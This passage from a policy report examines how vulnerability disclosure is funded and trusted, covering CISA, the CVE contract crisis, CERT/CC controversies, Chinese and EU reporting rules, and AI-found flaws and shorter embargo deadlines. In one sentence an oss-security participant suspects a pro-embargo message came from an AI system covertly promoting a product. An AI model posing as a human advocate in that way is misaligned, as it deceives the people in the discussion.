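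CISA has had no confirmed director at any point in Trump's second term. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the data company Palantir. LoSapio could struggle to win Senate approval, according to Geller in *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (2026). At his confirmation hearing, he avoided questions about CISA's budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, 2026).

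Some changes at CISA have causes other than the cuts. The agency ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September 2026, which CISA (2026) attributed to a new policy of ranking flaws by actual risk instead of severity scores alone. It still publishes alerts and a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use.

### The CVE contract in April 2025

The CVE numbering programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE's contract was due to expire on the 16th, and that week the CVE Board learned of a possible break in service, according to its minutes (2025). The news spread quickly because so much security software relies on CVE IDs.

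CISA rescued the programme overnight when it "executed the option period on the contract", according to its statement in SC Media's *CISA funds CVE program in the 11th hour of contract with MITRE*. An option lets the government extend a contract on terms already agreed, so CISA didn't need to negotiate a new one or ask Congress for a new law. The programme was in danger because the decision was left until the last night. In a statement quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE thanked supporters and mentioned only "incremental funding".

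The extension lasted 11 months, to 16 March 2026, and The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. Even if MITRE had received it all in a single year, that would be about 0.16% of the $37 billion market that MITRE says the programme supports. The sum is small for the industry as a whole, but no single company had much reason to pay it.

After a lapse, organisations with their own numbering authority could have kept assigning IDs they already held, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved a block as a precaution. Finders with no suitable vendor to ask for an ID, as in the Trojan Source case, would probably have suffered first. Coordination centres would also have found it harder to make sure that several vendors and their customers were discussing the same flaw.

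Funding problems at NIST, the standards agency that runs the US National Vulnerability Database, caused a backlog of thousands of vulnerabilities in early 2024. The backlog remained in June 2025, when two members of Congress asked the government's auditors to examine both programmes (Thompson and Lofgren, 2025). The database stayed online throughout, but many of its entries lacked the extra details its users expected.

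Several long-standing members of the CVE board had spent the previous year planning to break with the government by forming a nonprofit CVE Foundation, which they announced during the crisis. They wanted to remove what they called a "single point of failure", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). Luxembourg's national response team launched a decentralised numbering system at the same time, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since started its own.

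### What the 2026 contract changed

The extension was due to end in March 2026, but in January the CVE Board (2026) heard that funding would not run out then and that plans extended well beyond that month. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now appears to have a protected place in it. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, called this "a huge change".

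The account relies partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check it because the contract is secret. MITRE refused to show the contract to a board member who asked to see it. CSO Online also mentions an unanswered freedom-of-information request. The secrecy predates the crisis. In January 2024, Martin filed a records request, *CISA* (Martin, 2024), asking how much the Department of Homeland Security had paid for the programme in the previous year, and had received no answer by April.

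Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell how long the protection lasts or what would end it. The 24-member board mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Some members of Congress want a firmer basis for the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* that a planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law. That would make the programme harder to abandon, although Congress normally sets funding in a separate bill.

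The new contract makes the one sponsor more reliable but doesn't add a second. On the day of the rescue, Behlendorf, an open-source developer, argued in *CVE program averts swift end* (2025) that it would be a long time before anyone could take US government funding for granted. Behlendorf suggested borrowing the idea of RAID, which stores data across several disks so that it survives if one fails.

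A second sponsor can make a centre much less likely to lose its funding. Suppose each sponsor independently has a 10% chance of dropping out in any year. A centre with one sponsor then has a 41% chance of losing its funding at some point in five years (1 − 0.9^5). With two sponsors, each able and willing to pay the whole bill if the other leaves, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1%, which adds up to about 5% over five years. The five-year figure assumes that a sponsor who leaves can be replaced before the next year begins.

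In practice, sponsors usually pay a share each, so a centre with three equal sponsors has a 27% chance every year of losing at least a third of its budget. Sponsors also tend to drop out together. CERT/CC's sponsors are two US agencies that answer to the same president and Congress, and two software companies may cut spending in the same recession. Sponsors in different countries would be more independent, but they might disagree about who should be told of a flaw first.

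### How other countries pay

Since 2004, Japan has divided the work between two organisations. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, receives the reports. JPCERT/CC, a nonprofit, contacts the vendors and negotiates a disclosure date, and the two publish warnings jointly. JPCERT/CC's staff aren't civil servants, but the economy ministry commissions its coordination work, so it also depends heavily on one sponsor.

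The Netherlands has both a government centre and a volunteer one. The National Cyber Security Centre belongs to the justice ministry and can mediate between a reporter and a vendor. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), founded in 2019, relies on volunteers, who search the internet for vulnerable machines and warn their owners.

DIVD's best-known case began in April 2021, when it privately reported seven flaws in software made by Kaseya, a US company whose customers use it to manage other firms' computers. Kaseya had fixed some of them by 2 July, when criminals used one of the unfixed flaws to spread ransomware. DIVD had been scanning for exposed servers, so it could help warn their operators. By its count, the number reachable from the internet fell within two days from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140. Kaseya had also told customers to switch the servers off, so DIVD's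 warnings don't explain the whole drop. Volunteers can do expert work quickly, but a centre that relies on them can't guarantee that enough will be free for the next case.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each of the 27 member states to choose one of its national response teams as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The team's tasks include finding the affected vendors, helping reporters and negotiating disclosure dates. Governments must give these teams adequate resources, but the directive sets no figure for budget or staff. Since September 2026, the teams have also had to handle the reports that manufacturers must file under the Cyber Resilience Act when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

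If 27 governments each fund their own coordinator, a budget crisis in one would leave the other 26 in place. But each country needs people with the same scarce skills, and a small country may handle too few cases involving many vendors to keep its staff in practice. The teams also have to agree on who leads when a flaw affects several countries, as most flaws in widely used software do.

The American legal basis is looser. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* cites a provision under which the homeland security secretary "may", but does not have to, develop procedures for coordinating disclosures.

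## Why reporters and vendors trust a centre, and what has damaged that trust

A coordination centre depends on people giving it information that they could sell. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* reports that intelligence agencies and military hackers spend millions of dollars on flaws that nobody has fixed. The researcher who takes the router flaw to CERT/CC doesn't have to report it and gets no payment from the centre. They have to believe that the centre won't use the flaw to break into routers, sell early access to it, or pass it to someone who would exploit it. The manufacturers need to believe this too, and that the centre won't give a rival a head start.

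*CERT, Tor, and Disclosure Coordination*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that coordinators should preferably work for "a relatively neutral party", but that a truly neutral one is unlikely to exist while governments spend so much on cyberwar. Large companies coordinate some disclosures themselves, but they have a stake in the outcome, and researchers can't count on their help.

### Early warnings for a fee

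In April 2001, CERT/CC, its parent institute and an electronics trade association launched the Internet Security Alliance. Members would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, and learn of new threats 45 days before the public, according to InternetNews' *Groups: Pay Us for a Heads-up on Security Threats*. The alliance also offered security advice and planned to certify members' networks. Nasdaq, the insurer AIG and Mellon Financial were among the first to join.

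CERT/CC had introduced its 45-day deadline six months earlier to give vendors time to write fixes. Most companies that joined the alliance would have no fixes to write and would use the time to protect their own networks. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for federal agencies, already received confidential early warnings, according to press coverage quoted in *Cashing in on Vaporware*. Federal agencies paid CERT/CC $3.5 million a year, as much as fifty alliance members paying the top fee.

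Jeffrey Carpenter, CERT/CC's manager, defended the arrangement in Fisher (2003), *NGS Software to Cease All Future Work With CERT*. He said the government didn't want to provide all the money because industry also benefited from the work. That is a fair point, since companies had little reason to pay for coordination they could get for free. CERT/CC also stressed that it wouldn't collect the fees directly, according to Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions*. That seems to make little difference, because the alliance sponsored CERT/CC's operations.

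Levy (2001) objected that any group of that size would leak. A criminal with a business name, a post office box and a website could buy advance notice for $2,500. The fees also created a conflict of interest, because members paid to know before the public did and a shorter embargo would make their membership less valuable. A finder could not rule out that this influenced publication dates.

Brian Martin, who helped run the hacking information site Attrition.org, had a different complaint. He told InternetNews that CERT/CC often learned of threats from public mailing lists, at the same time as everyone else. If so, paying members were getting less than the advertised 45 days' advance notice, and their early access put the public at less of a disadvantage.

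CERT/CC lost a valuable source in early 2003 because it told its paying sponsors about vulnerabilities before patches were available. NGS Software, a British security company, had reported six vulnerabilities to CERT/CC, and one of the vendors then told NGS that government departments had been in touch about them. Mark Litchfield, an NGS co-founder, complained about the early warnings in InternetNews' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*. In a message to a public mailing list, quoted by the Computer Crime Research Center (2003), he called the practice "a betrayal of trust". He thought the discoverer and the vendor should decide who else to tell, and he resented CERT/CC taking money for research that his company had given away.

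Carpenter replied that the policy was on CERT/CC's website and "shouldn't have been a surprise". The policy had been in place for more than two years, but Litchfield had reported six flaws without knowing about it. NGS offered to continue under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC declined, and NGS said it would report only to vendors from then on. NGS had discovered the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm exploited, so CERT/CC could no longer expect early notice of some very serious vulnerabilities.

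### Research on Tor

Tor is free software that hides who is communicating with whom online by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. On 30 January 2014, 115 new machines joined the network and began an attack to identify its users. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, removed them on 4 July. During the attack, researchers at CERT, the part of the Software Engineering Institute that includes CERT/CC, proposed a talk on Tor for the Black Hat security conference, according to Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014).

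The talk never took place, and the researchers did not warn the Tor Project beforehand. *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) calls this "particularly strange", since CERT's job included making sure software makers heard about flaws before criminals did. Tor's developers had to work out what had happened from hints the researchers had given.

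Cryptography Engineering's *Why the Tor attack matters* reports that a court document that came to light in November 2015 credited a "university-based research institute" with the work that identified the defendant in a case about Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. The Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* says the project had been told that Carnegie Mellon was paid at least $1 million. The FBI called reports of a payment inaccurate but did not say that it had paid nothing. In February 2016, the judge in the case wrote that the Software Engineering Institute had identified the defendant's internet address during Tor research funded by the Defense Department, and that investigators had obtained the address by subpoena.

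Schneier concluded in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?* that CERT/CC had "lost its credibility as an honest broker". These accounts give no sign that a coordinator misused a report from an outside finder. But the coordinators and the researchers worked for the same institute, and outsiders could not see what separated them. Someone who found a flaw in privacy software would reasonably wonder whether a report to CERT/CC might end up as research material. Outsiders were even unsure what CERT did. The Shostack post first stated that coordination was no longer a big part of CERT's work, and was corrected after CERT/CC's staff explained that they still did it.

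The subpoena is the harder problem for a centre, because a court can order it to release information it sincerely promised not to sell or share.

CERT/CC appears to have recovered much of its standing. Trojan Source, which describes a flaw reported to CERT/CC in 2021, says the centre's involvement made the report more credible. In August 2026, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and vendors "have decades of trust built with CERT/CC". But finders who quietly stopped reporting to the centre after 2014 would be hard to notice, particularly without yearly case numbers.

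### Reporting to governments

China and the European Union now require companies to report certain flaws to the authorities, while reporting to CISA's platform in the United States remains voluntary.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies operating in China | Manufacturers selling in the EU | Anyone who chooses to |
| Which flaws | Any in their products | Those that attackers are already exploiting | Any they choose to report |
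| Deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Where reports go | Industry ministry | EU reporting platform | CISA's VINCE-NT |
| Start | September 2021 | 11 September 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

Three Chinese government bodies issued rules on vulnerability disclosure in July 2021, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). A company must notify the industry ministry of a flaw before patching it or making it public. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Chambers, 2026) still lists the two-day deadline for notifying the ministry. The rules also ban people from giving details of a vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, according to *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (The Record). On its face, this ban prevents a researcher in China from asking CERT/CC for help with a vendor that won't reply.

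The ministry shares reports with the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, according to an account of Cary and Del Rosso's study reposted by Low (2023). Other recipients include a university and a security firm that have both cooperated with military hacking campaigns. This gives hackers an opportunity to use the reports, but doesn't prove that they used any particular one. In Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China*, Cary said that the government is "piggybacking" on company bounties. Finders still report to a company for the reward, and the company has to pass the flaw on.

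Companies have reason to take the rule seriously. The ministry suspended a partnership with the technology company Alibaba for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. The legal basis for the suspension is unclear, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022).

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much narrower, requiring reports only of flaws under active attack and severe security incidents. A report of such a flaw reveals less, because at least one attacker already knows about it. A leak can still help other attackers, because manufacturers will often have to report the flaw before they have a patch. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the resulting register both a strong defensive tool and "an extraordinary target".

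The act therefore lets authorities delay passing a report on. If a report went to all 27 national coordinators, and each had a 1% chance of leaking it (the invented figure used earlier for vendors), the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%. Delay lowers that risk but leaves defenders in other countries uninformed during an attack.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reporting platform. The platform did not accept voluntary reports at launch, according to ComplexDiscovery, so it could not replace a coordination centre that takes reports from independent finders.

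### Defence and attack with the same information

Governments have a good argument for being told about flaws early. They can see which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, and they can reach operators that a router manufacturer has never heard of. In the router case, CISA could ask hospitals to switch off remote access to the device while the thirty manufacturers worked on a fix. Small towns and local utilities without security staff would probably benefit most. The US government's response team received no notice before Meltdown and Spectre became public, so it could not prepare such advice.

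CISA also argues that public control brings accountability. In a dispute over who should run the CVE numbering programme, it compared software flaws to safety problems in cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025). It warned that private companies have conflicts of interest too. The board members who proposed an independent foundation in April 2025 had already argued that a single government shouldn't sponsor something the whole world relies on.

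Those governments also attack computers. The United States has used vulnerabilities offensively since at least the 1990s, but its agencies had no common procedure for weighing attack against defence until 2010, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies now decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for government use. The Century Foundation criticises the process as secretive. The National Security Agency (NSA) reported in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, but the remaining 9% could include the most dangerous ones.

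CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* says that flaws reported to CISA for coordination are exempt from this process. The exemption should reassure a finder who fears that officials will vote to keep a reported flaw for spying. It doesn't, on its own, limit who else in government can read the report while the vendor works on a fix. Such access became a greater concern when CISA moved cases from a university's servers to its own.

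Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI-related reports, has more official partners. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. The executive order published in the Federal Register (2026) required the Treasury to consult the NSA's director, among others, when setting it up. This doesn't mean the NSA sees the reports. Moussouris objected that the Treasury has neither a coordination mission nor working relationships with researchers and vendors.

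Vendors worry about legal trouble as well as espionage. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies had seen few details of how the government would protect them if they voluntarily reported an unfixed flaw. A 2015 law offers some protection from lawsuits and regulators for sharing threat information. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's briefing from early September, advised companies to check whether the law covered their participation, and noted that it was due to expire at the end of the month.

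### Safeguards

Published access rules help most against hidden sharing and the sale of early notice. Finders can read VINCE's rules, for example, to learn who will see a report before they send it. The NGS dispute suggests that a centre should also show these rules on its reporting form, including whether sponsors get early notice, as CERT/CC's sometimes still do. A centre also needs to check who is asking for access. CERT/CC uses a two-person validation process before it adds an unfamiliar user to a vendor's group on VINCE, which makes it harder for Levy's imagined criminal with a post office box to get in.

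Separating coordination from offensive research addresses the fear that a centre will exploit the vulnerabilities reported to it. Coordinators could work in a different organisation from offensive researchers, or at least keep their files where those researchers can't open them. CISA's exemption separates the decisions, but a finder also needs to know that the files are separate. An outside auditor could check the access logs and publish the result. Neither separation nor auditing would protect the files from a subpoena, but a centre could limit what a subpoena would reveal by keeping less information that identifies reporters.

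Anonymity protects the finder from an angry vendor or government, but it does not stop someone from misusing the flaw. On VINCE, reporters can use a pseudonym and still take part in the case. Even with a pseudonym, a researcher in China might find the legal risk of contacting a foreign centre too great.

Giving vendors equal notice addresses the worry about favouritism. A centre that notifies vendors in stages can still treat those with the same role in the repair alike, whatever they pay. China's rule makes equal treatment harder. If CERT/CC tells all thirty router manufacturers at once, those operating in China may have to report the flaw to the ministry within 48 hours, weeks before the others have a fix. If CERT/CC tells the companies operating in China later, it treats them differently because of where they do business, and their customers get less protection. CERT/CC could explain this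 conflict to the manufacturers at the start and give those companies a shorter embargo, but their customers would still be somewhat less protected.

These safeguards offer little protection against intruders. A government platform that stores reports of unfixed flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries", as Moussouris put it, because one break-in could reveal flaws in hundreds of products. A centre could limit the damage by deleting working attack code once vendors have reproduced the flaw, although it might need the code again to test their fixes.

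## How AI-found flaws change the workload and the deadlines

AI systems now find vulnerabilities in ordinary software faster than people can check and fix them. Coordinators therefore receive more reports and take longer to handle each case. Delay is also more dangerous, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo.

### The volume of reports

The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows these totals as of 2 November 2026 for flaws found over the previous year.

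| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidate flaws, judge their severity and write reports on the real ones. They have reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic says this human review limits the pace. Their work produced 1,862 of the reports to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without the same independent check, sometimes because maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and these may include false alarms. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, including flaws already reported by others and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

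*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reports in 281 projects on 22 May and 5,087 in 680 projects by November. Anthropic had therefore sent an average of 21 new reports a day. Luta Security's July post, *Gold Eagle*, reported that 97 of the first 1,600 or so had been fixed. The share fixed has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but unfixed reports have tripled to about 4,500. Some of the unfixed reports are recent, and fixes take time.

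In a year, Anthropic alone reported more than seven times as many flaws as the roughly 670 cases estimated earlier for CERT/CC. Most of Anthropic's reports go straight to maintainers, though, and a single CERT/CC case can involve dozens of vendors.

The government's coordinators are also busier. In August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led vulnerability response at CISA, said her team was dealing with 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE IDs so far in 2026. The CVE programme has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign IDs to some of the flaws their models find, which moves part of the work to the companies whose models create it.

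Better reports don't necessarily take less time to check. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that inaccurate AI-written reports flooded maintainers in the first four months of the year. The models then improved and most reports became valid, but the wrong ones also became more convincing. Maintainers sometimes find it easier to "fix" a doubtful flaw than to prove it isn't there. These reports may also drive away skilled people. One researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) had contributed for a decade, but did not expect to keep sending original work to certain bounty programmes because they no longer distinguished it from reports by people with no credibility.

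### Should maintainers stop keeping these flaws secret?

Some maintainers doubt that an embargo is worth the trouble for a flaw that an AI system found. Stanley (2026) raised the question in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on the public open-source security mailing list oss-security. He described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using large language models (LLMs). He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in private. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret fix might make the flaw easier for other users to find. This risk is speculative, and Stanley asked how long such a leak would take.

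In May, Alan Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS server programs seemed to agree with Stanley. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, explained the reasoning. Working in secret takes effort and can delay a fix. If another researcher runs the same tool, the maintainer gets a duplicate report, and if an attacker runs it, attacks begin while the maintainer is still keeping the flaw secret.

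*Re* (ROI AI, 2026), a message sent from a company's sales address, called public reporting careless. It argued that publication puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers, and that duplicate reports are useful because they show which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with an AI system promoting a product. The objection to publication is still reasonable, because an attacker who could find a flaw with an AI tool may not have looked at that project yet.

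Dropping the embargo makes most sense for a minor flaw in a single project, where the maintainer can publish a fix within a day or two. It is much riskier when other vendors must adapt the fix, as in the router example.

### How likely is rediscovery?

Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery but doesn't give a figure. VulnCheck, a security company, found several entries in Anthropic's published records where the fix seemed to predate the report to the maintainer. It also described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. These cases show that different teams are finding the same flaws, but not how often. An AI model's results vary from one run to the next, so a second search of the same code may miss what the first one found.

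The choice of deadline depends heavily on the rediscovery rate. The table uses two invented rates, each constant from month to month.

| Length of embargo | Rediscovery if the monthly chance is 5% | Rediscovery if the monthly chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 30% |
| 45 days | 7% | 41% |
| 90 days | 14% | 66% |

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk by nine percentage points at the lower rate and 36 at the higher one. It also leaves vendors less time, so at the pace assumed earlier, the share with a fix ready at publication falls from 88% to 50%. At the lower rate, the shorter embargo looks like a poor trade, particularly since some people who rediscover a flaw will report it rather than exploit it.

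### Anthropic's new deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortens the company's deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Reports already in progress on that date keep their old deadlines.

| Step | Old policy | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
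| Publish any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Go to an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't replied | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Publish full technical details once a patch is available | After 45 days | After 30 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

The deadlines in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* are targets. The company may grant a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days, or another seven if attackers are already using the flaw. It will agree a timetable with the vendor when a fix requires changing a technical standard or reaches users slowly, as in critical infrastructure. If a patch comes out before the deadline, Anthropic aims to tell the public about the flaw then but hold back the full details. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw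 is, but the seven-day target still applies when Anthropic has credible evidence of attacks.

Anthropic also promises to label AI-found flaws as such, include a suggested patch where it can, and agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. It isn't clear how many of the 3,225 reports that bypassed the outside firms would fall under this exception.

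### The PHP flaws

The best-known AI-found flaws of 2026 were two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in the programming language PHP. They could let an attacker run code on a web server remotely. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, according to the headline of *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the flaws set off a worldwide rush to install fixes.

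One of the flaws had been known in some form since an outside audit in 2024. PHP's developers argued over how to fix it, because some options could break existing websites or require changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice. Few developers understood that part of the code, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run commands on a server. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

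The matter became urgent in August 2026. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. Calif's work was part of an OpenAI initiative, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), that combines AI searches with expert human review and help with fixes. OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The auditors had already noticed signs of the older flaw, so AI may have helped more by showing how serious it was than by finding it.

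The response took about two months. Before the planned release, a forum user who didn't know about the embargo revealed the secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The software security company Chainguard also shipped the fixes to its customers early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't withstand scrutiny. CERT/CC also considers an embargo over once there is evidence of attacks, so the dispute is about how good the evidence was. A neutral coordinator might have helped to judge that evidence, though it couldn't have stopped Chainguard from shipping early.

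The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, published its information sooner than planned. On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. CISA then gave US federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). At that point it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

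### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI turned the PHP response into a general plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. For example, a hosting company can test a temporary defence, and a distributor can adapt the fix for an older version.
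3. Those handling the response bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, those involved publish guidance and help operators install it.

The plan grants an organisation early access based on its role in protecting others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Each participant receives only what its job requires, such as signs of an attack to look for or a working exploit. The group reconsiders the timing if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, or work on the fix stalls.

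This resembles the rounds of notification Art Manion of CERT/CC described after Meltdown and Spectre, except that governments learn of the flaw before most downstream vendors do. The maintainers make the final decision on who gets early access, which respects their position but gives them more work. PHP's small team had struggled for months to agree on a fix, and under this plan a similar team would also have to judge requests from hosting companies around the world. A coordination centre could take over much of that work.

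OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had already introduced a policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software. That policy, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), covers open-source and commercial products. The new plan deals with the hardest cases but leaves open how long embargoes should last, how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to fix old versions that no longer get updates. OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should ever use a vulnerability to break into and patch their own systems after losing administrative access.

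### Are shorter deadlines justified?

Anthropic argues that a 90-day deadline made sense when people could expect a flaw to stay secret for months, and that AI can now help write the fixes. Attackers can also use AI to build an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This speed is a good reason to fix flaws sooner, but it also makes publishing an unfixed flaw more dangerous.

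Maintainers haven't sped up to match. Only 12% of Anthropic's reports have led to a known fix, and Anthropic still hasn't published some high and critical flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago. It is giving the affected maintainers another 30 days and will start publishing the overdue reports on 1 January 2027. Neither the maintainers nor Anthropic kept to 90 days in these cases, so a 30-day deadline will be difficult for both.

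The PHP response also took longer than the 44 days that the new policy would normally allow for a critical flaw, including the usual extension. It lasted about two months, even with OpenAI's help. Anthropic could make an exception for an unusually complex repair, and a flaw in PHP would surely qualify. A project whose only maintainer works on it at weekends might find it harder to get an exception, especially if the maintainer is too busy to reply.

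Technical details can also become public before equipment that is slow to update has been fixed. Suppose the maker of the router's component releases a fix on day 10. Anthropic would normally publish the full technical details on day 40, so the thirty manufacturers would have 30 days to adapt the fix, test it and get it onto routers in people's homes. Many owners would still be running the old version on day 40. The policy allows a longer wait when a flaw affects an unusually large number of products, but someone has to tell Anthropic which products contain the component.

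A 30-day deadline seems reasonable for a web browser or cloud service with paid staff and automatic updates, but it is harder to defend for routers and industrial equipment. The time needed depends more on how quickly a fix can reach users than on severity, which measures how much damage a flaw could do. Anthropic's exceptions allow for this, but a deadline based on both severity and update speed would give vendors of slow-to-update products more certainty.

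### Gold Eagle

In mid-July, the White House (2026) responded to the volume of reports by launching Gold Eagle, a Treasury-run clearinghouse, under an executive order of 2 June. Companies, open-source projects and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily report AI-found flaws to it. The government also plans to search for flaws itself with advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

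The White House promises to coordinate scanning so that participants don't waste effort scanning the same software, then check the findings, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, an official described a joint team of government and industry engineers who would work on the fixes.

Gold Eagle feeds into the existing coordinators rather than replacing them. The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, helped build the system that receives the reports. An institute spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE would use AI to analyse and rank the reports, then pass them to CERT/CC for possible disclosure. ExecutiveGov reported that CISA described Gold Eagle that month as an addition to VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that CISA advised people to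 keep using VINCE itself for "traditional" reports. Some press reports on the launch called the new system "VINTS", which may be a mishearing of VINCE-NT, the platform CISA opened in September. It isn't clear whether reports still go on to CERT/CC now that CISA's own cases have moved to VINCE-NT.

Experts disagree about which parts of Gold Eagle will be useful. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security saw value in removing false and duplicate reports before they reach maintainers. Lorenc thought checking reports was a somewhat outdated concern, because companies using the latest models had become much better at it. He wanted the government to tell people about flaws and what to do about them. Moussouris did not expect Gold Eagle to control who scans what, since researchers outside it will search wherever they like. She also doubted that a central body could rank fixes correctly for a hospital, a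 bank and a federal agency at once.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, thought the government should rebuild CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Industry had already set up three overlapping projects: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Banks also have reason to be cautious, because telling Gold Eagle about a flaw could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, according to a lawyer cited in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026).

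Money may be the most serious obstacle. The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing resources. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months for an analyst.

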